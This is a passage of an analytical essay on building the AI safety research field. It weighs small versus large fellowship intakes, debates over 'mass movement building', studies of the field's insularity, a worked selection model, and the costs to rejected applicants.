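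A separate dispute is whether AI safety should become a popular movement with public campaigns. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht writes that this would probably do more harm than good. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay on the AI news site Transformer, criticises the field's old belief that a small group of very smart people could save the world without the public's help. But when people in the field objected to "mass movement building" in 2022 and 2023, they mostly meant recruiting and training researchers too quickly.

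### The case for a small intake

The argument for concentration rests on the idea that a few researchers produce most of a field's value. If so, a mentor may do more good by spending ten hours with one outstanding newcomer than one hour with each of ten ordinary ones. The choice is more pressing because supervisors are scarce.

Critics of rapid growth also worry about standards of reasoning. Newcomers need time to learn which ideas have already failed, and they learn this mostly from people who were there before them. If a field grows by a fraction g in a year and nobody leaves, then

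share of people in their first year = g / (1 + g)

McAleese found that technical research grew 21% a year, a rate at which about one person in six is new. If the field doubled every year, half would be new.

According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, some people find the arguments for AI risk confusing but accept the conclusion anyway. They may then work on useless solutions or make arguments that machine-learning experts can easily refute. The post also considers the opposing view that people can do useful work without fully understanding why AI safety matters. That seems true for an engineer building monitoring software to a clear specification, but not for someone choosing what a research team should do.

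Recruitment can also become an end in itself. A newcomer might reason that recruiting two similar people would do more good than working alone. *Now what* calls this a "pyramid scheme argument", because if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research.

### How unequal scientific output is

Studies of science in general support the idea that a few people produce a large share of the work. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 have two and one has ten. Under this rule, if nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with ten or more write 45% of the total.

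A much larger study, published by John Ioannidis and two colleagues in 2014, found an even more unequal pattern. Fewer than 1% of about 15 million scientists had published something every year from 1996 to 2011, but they wrote or co-wrote about 42% of all papers and 87% of papers with more than 1,000 citations.

These figures exaggerate the differences between individuals. Senior scientists put their names on papers that their students mostly wrote, and early success brings money and good students, which lead to more success. Many people with only one paper left research. Citations also measure attention better than usefulness, and a popular method in AI safety could turn out to be a dead end.

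Nobody seems to have measured how unequal contributions to AI safety are. In the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, readers disagreed about what share of the field did meaningful work, and one suspected that the two sides were counting different people. For example, fifty people doing meaningful work would be 5% of a field of 1,000 but half of a field of 100.

Even if a few people matter far more than the rest, a small intake makes sense only if selectors can recognise them in advance. Otherwise, a small program will miss most of the best people, and each one missed will be a greater loss because they matter so much more. Such large differences between people are therefore a good reason to invest heavily in researchers who have already done outstanding work, but a weak reason to admit few beginners.

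### The dispute over "mass movement building"

In May 2023, MATS published *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, a reply to critics of rapid growth. It didn't name the critics, and one reader asked for links. MATS was probably replying in part to Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong and had opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects.

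Lightcone closed the office after about a year and a half, and Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace published their reasons in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. They had come to doubt that the existing community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and the office's value had depended heavily on that. One commenter replied that an office helps some kinds of work more than others, so it could do good even if the community as a whole did harm.

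A 2022 memo may have been another target. Kidd later described it in *AI safety undervalues founders* as an influential argument that mass movement building would dilute the field's quality.

One of the three criticisms MATS answered was that there were too few jobs. It replied that alumni create jobs as well as fill them. Three alumni had started teams or organisations that were hiring, including Apollo Research. MATS also expected more employers and funders to enter the field. This answer has held up only partly, because many have since entered but employers still lack people to supervise juniors.

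Critics also feared that programs would supply researchers for capabilities work. MATS replied that its median fellow was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates, so most would have worked in machine learning anyway. It also paid fellows much less than an industry internship would, and described the low pay as a deliberate barrier to entry. Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships pay more, so they lack this barrier.

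MATS guessed that one additional safety researcher was worth five to ten additional capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve. By that estimate, a cohort that added five people to capabilities work would need to add only one to safety to break even. But MATS compared median researchers in both fields, and someone good enough for MATS would probably be much better than the median capabilities researcher.

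The third criticism was that newcomers would defer to their mentors instead of thinking for themselves. MATS pointed out that fellows had to write their own research plans, spent far more time with each other than with mentors, and could change mentors if their interests diverged. It also tried to house people from different streams together and mix them in discussion groups. MATS has since made its discussions voluntary and cut its seminars by about half, so fellows probably hear fewer opposing views unless they look for them.

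Kidd has also argued that frontier AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year after the 2022 memo, apparently without worrying about dilution. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that hires badly may soon find that its product doesn't work, while a safety field could spend years on a mistaken idea without noticing. Kidd accepts that funders are sometimes right to restrain an organisation's growth. His broader complaint, that such caution discourages people from founding organisations, is more convincing now that the field has plenty of trained juniors and few places to employ them.

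### The case for breadth

Three days after the MATS reply, Kidd (2023) argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that the field needed more teams working at the same time, because the existing teams wouldn't have time to try one idea after another if AI advanced quickly. He also wanted research agendas that would fail for different reasons, because the field had no settled theory.

That condition matters as much as the number of teams. If n research agendas each have a probability p of success and are independent, then

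chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, ten independent agendas have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and twenty have a 64% chance. If all the agendas instead depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being wrong, and each has a 10% chance of success if it is right and none otherwise, the average is still 5%. But the chance of at least one success falls to 33% with ten agendas and 44% with twenty. Going from ten to twenty therefore adds only 11 percentage points, compared with 24 when the agendas are independent. People who have read the same books and learned from the same mentors are more likely to share assumptions, so adding more of them may help much less than adding the same number of people with independent ideas.

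Outsiders can also bring ideas that leading researchers have overlooked or discouraged. Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues studied areas of the life sciences in which an eminent researcher had died early. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This is evidence that leading figures can keep newcomers out of a field, even if they don't mean to. AI safety may be especially vulnerable because a few mentors and funders strongly influence which projects go ahead.

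People in some other fields already have skills that AI safety needs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that, in one recent analysis, nearly half of the AI-company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required information-security skills, but that very few safety programs train people for this work. Teaching an experienced security engineer about AI risk would probably be quicker than training a student to become a security engineer.

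One participant in an online discussion went further and suggested that the world might be better off without a single AI safety field. Existing fields would study the risks in their own ways, probably with worse reasoning, but would be less exposed to the incentives of AI companies. That would lose a lot of specialised knowledge, and existing disciplines might not take responsibility for the worst risks. It seems better to bring people from other fields into AI safety while they keep their ties to those fields.

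### Ahmed's study of the AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when its funding was growing fast. They started with people and organisations that had received grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his company went bankrupt. They also interviewed members of the community.

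*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* covers four activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It concludes that effective altruists and people concerned about existential risk or the very distant future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and the online forums, and takes a job at an AI company. In their spare time, they read the forums' research on making language models safer.

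Ahmed criticised the community more directly in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said its members came mostly from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics and philosophy, and that it was less interdisciplinary than people claimed. Members often posted research online without peer review and quickly built on each other's work. She also wanted leading figures to say what would be lost if they were wrong, including people's time and careers. But she found most interviewees very earnest, and agreed with a friend who didn't want to discard everything the community was working on.

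The study describes a real pattern, consistent with Coefficient Giving's survey, in which many respondents credited the same few groups and writers. But its starting point probably made the field look more uniform than it was, because people funded by the same grantmaker tend to share that grantmaker's views. A study of one community also can't show whether it is more insular than other young fields. The field has also changed since 2022. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that ties to effective altruism excluded outsiders, but finds that AI safety has since broadened to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems.

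Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that research meant to prevent catastrophic failures needs stricter standards of evidence than ordinary AI research, and proposes eight principles, including independent verification. In a pilot, he checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite one could be as high as 28%, and he did all the coding himself. Still, the result suggests that researchers in this field are willing to admit uncertainty but rarely check each other's work. A program could address both the shortage of checking and the lack of projects for beginners by asking some fellows to replicate recent papers.

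In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure insularity by looking at who writes papers together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two.

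This is better evidence of a divide than interviews, but it doesn't show that AI safety researchers are unusually closed, since ethics researchers also worked mostly with each other. Roytburg and Miller compared the results with randomly shuffled networks, which would make almost any two specialities look separate. A comparison with two other neighbouring fields would be more informative. In their data, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both safety and ethics. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research first appears.

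People in the field have practical reasons for being insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes Alex Altair, who found it much easier to recruit people he already knew for a research team. Hobbhahn complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But language-processing researchers complain in the same article that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods. Transformer's criticism of the funders' influence is more credible because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both Transformer and many of the programs it writes about.

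The reinvented methods are the clearest example of insularity wasting researchers' time. Training programs could reduce the problem by having someone from a relevant outside discipline review fellows' plans before they start. This would take a few hours per project and wouldn't require admitting more fellows.

### Who takes part

There seems to be no public comparison of the main programs by participants' gender or university, so it is hard to tell how narrow the field is or at which stage it narrows. If women made up 20% of both applicants and fellows in a program, the problem would lie mostly in who applied. If they made up 40% of applicants but 20% of fellows, the program would need to examine its selection. Programs could publish the percentages for applicants and fellows without identifying anyone.

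Some evidence suggests that recruitment itself has been narrow. In 2023 MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety chat groups, courses, job boards and forums. It asked people interested in that summer's program how they had heard of it, and the 381 answers showed that they mostly came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. MATS also tried advertising on a popular YouTube channel, expecting this to make the average applicant somewhat weaker, but few extra people applied at first. Sixty-three of the top 100 American universities still have no AI safety group.

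The field is more diverse in nationality than in location. About half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States, but the program takes place in Berkeley and London. People elsewhere have some local options, especially for early training. TARA teaches in Australia, and ML4Good has run camps in France, Canada and South Africa. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers, and the Talos Fellowship prepares people for European AI policy work.

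Local programs spare people the cost of moving and the difficulty of getting a visa, and they suit policy work particularly well. Technical training is harder to offer in many places because experienced mentors are concentrated in a few cities. Remote programs such as SPAR can help, but fellows who never meet anyone in person make fewer contacts, as happened in the 2022 summer programs.

### A worked example of intake size

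Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program that can admit either the top 50 or the top 200. Assume that their selection scores and later performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes even the best ways of assessing candidates as only moderately correlated with job performance, and the best single method in Sackett's review of hiring research reached 0.42.

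If q is the share of applicants admitted, z is the cut-off score and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that score, then

average performance of those admitted = correlation × φ(z) / q

The top 5% of applicants score an average of 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so their average performance is 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03. The top 20% score an average of 1.40 above the mean, so their average performance is 0.70.

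The program may care more about the ten people who would perform best, the top 1%. Their performance averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so their scores average 0.5 × 2.67 = 1.33, with a spread of about 0.87. The cut-off is 1.64 for the small program and 0.84 for the large one, so about 36% of them get into the small program and about 71% into the large one.

| Assumed correlation | Average performance, 50 places | Average performance, 200 places | Best ten admitted, 50 places | Best ten admitted, 200 places |
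|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 6.1 | 9.2 |

The large program needs four times as much supervision. If each fellow gets 36 hours with a mentor, the average for MATS fellows in winter 2023-24, the small program uses 1,800 hours and the large one 7,200. At a correlation of 0.5, the first 50 places use 500 hours for each person they admit from the best ten. The other 150 places use about 1,540 hours for each additional person from the best ten, or roughly nine months of an experienced researcher's working time.

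That could be very worthwhile if the best researchers contribute many times as much as the average one. So someone who believes contributions are this unequal should sometimes prefer the larger program, as long as it can find enough mentors.

More accurate selection makes the small program more attractive. At a correlation of 0.7, its 50 places use about 300 hours for each member of the best ten they include, while the extra places use about 1,800 hours for each additional member.

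The choice also depends on how much mentoring is available. If mentors have only 1,800 hours in total, 200 fellows get nine hours each, or 45 minutes a week over 12 weeks. At a correlation of 0.5, the large program is better for the top ten only if each of them gains at least half as much from nine hours as from 36. At 0.7, they would have to gain at least two-thirds as much. A confident programmer with a clear project might gain that much, but someone still learning to choose a research question probably wouldn't.

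The example favours the small program because it leaves out any benefit to the other fellows. It also overstates the value of finding the best people by ignoring the chance that they would have succeeded anyway. A program meant to change people's careers should look for those who are both very good and unlikely to enter the field without help.

### Middle courses

A program can avoid much of this trade-off by giving the top 200 applicants a cheap trial, then using the trial and the original application to choose 50 for full supervision. If the two together had a correlation of 0.7 with later performance, the final 50 would include, on average, between five and six of the best ten, compared with 3.6 if the program chose 50 from applications alone.

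Selectors won't learn much about how well people do research unless the trial includes some. Nanda's online program at MATS already does this on a small scale. A discussion course such as BlueDot's is much cheaper, but selectors would probably learn less from it. SPAR's part-time projects are somewhere in between. MATS and other fellowships could ask SPAR mentors for a short assessment of each applicant they have supervised.

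Another middle course is to train supervisors first. Suppose 20 mentors can each supervise two fellows a year, for a total of 40. If they instead spent half their time in the first year preparing ten new mentors, they would train only 20 fellows that year but the enlarged group could train 60 in each later year. Both plans would produce 80 fellows after two years, but after three the second would have produced 140, compared with 120 for the first.

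Someone who expects the most important decisions about AI to come within two years might therefore prefer to train fellows immediately. The example also assumes that a new mentor needs only a year of preparation, which is realistic for people who have already led research or engineering teams in another field, but not for most recent fellows.

This is one of the best arguments for recruiting mid-career people. In 2023 about 10% of MATS fellows were postdoctoral researchers, and MATS wanted more. It had relied on the AI safety community to reach them, but admitted that this didn't seem to be working. Żurek thinks new research programs would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or filled particular gaps. She adds that people who care less about the field's mission may be less likely to stay, but a program can make a bigger difference to those who do stay. A program for experienced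 people could therefore accept applicants who are less committed at first, provided it checks a few years later whether they have stayed.

The three decisions have fairly clear answers when taken separately. Cheap introductory courses can admit many people. Full-time fellowships should grow only as fast as good supervision does, and a larger share of their fellows should be senior people from other professions. The main uncertainty is how much additional beginners would contribute when employers can hire so few of them.

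### People who are encouraged and then turned away

When programs admit many people to a field with few jobs, many will prepare for a career they don't get. If 100 people each spend six months without pay trying to enter the field and 20 find jobs, the other 80 have given up a total of 40 years of paid work. Some will have learned useful skills or found another way to help. Others will have spent their savings or left a degree. These losses don't appear in a program's budget, so a funder who looks only at cost per researcher will recruit too many people.

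Even applying takes more time than it seems to. The first form for MATS's summer 2026 program took most people one or two hours, so the 2,077 rejected applicants together spent roughly 2,000 to 4,000 hours on that form alone, more than the 1,800 hours of mentoring that 50 fellows would receive. People who reached the later stages spent much longer.

One organiser has suggested telling newcomers that AI safety offers real careers and job security to people with the necessary skills, and that they shouldn't wait for permission to start. This may help people who underrate themselves, but few beginners can tell whether they have the skills, and programs can't judge this very accurately either. Someone else in the same discussion pointed out that an employer with 300 to 500 applicants for one position will turn away many who are almost as good as the person it hires. Some of those rejected will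 leave the field because they need an income, even if it could have used them.

Rejection can do more harm to people who come to see the work as a moral duty. Being turned down by a program that claims to be protecting humanity may hurt more than being turned down for a job at a bank, because it may feel like a judgment on whether they can do anything worthwhile.

Programs should publish how many of their participants, including those who don't reply to surveys, have paid work in the field a year later. They should also tell applicants that other careers are a normal outcome. Early training can admit many people without doing much harm if participants can combine it with a job or degree, as at BlueDot and TARA, and if nobody encourages them to quit their jobs before they have an offer.
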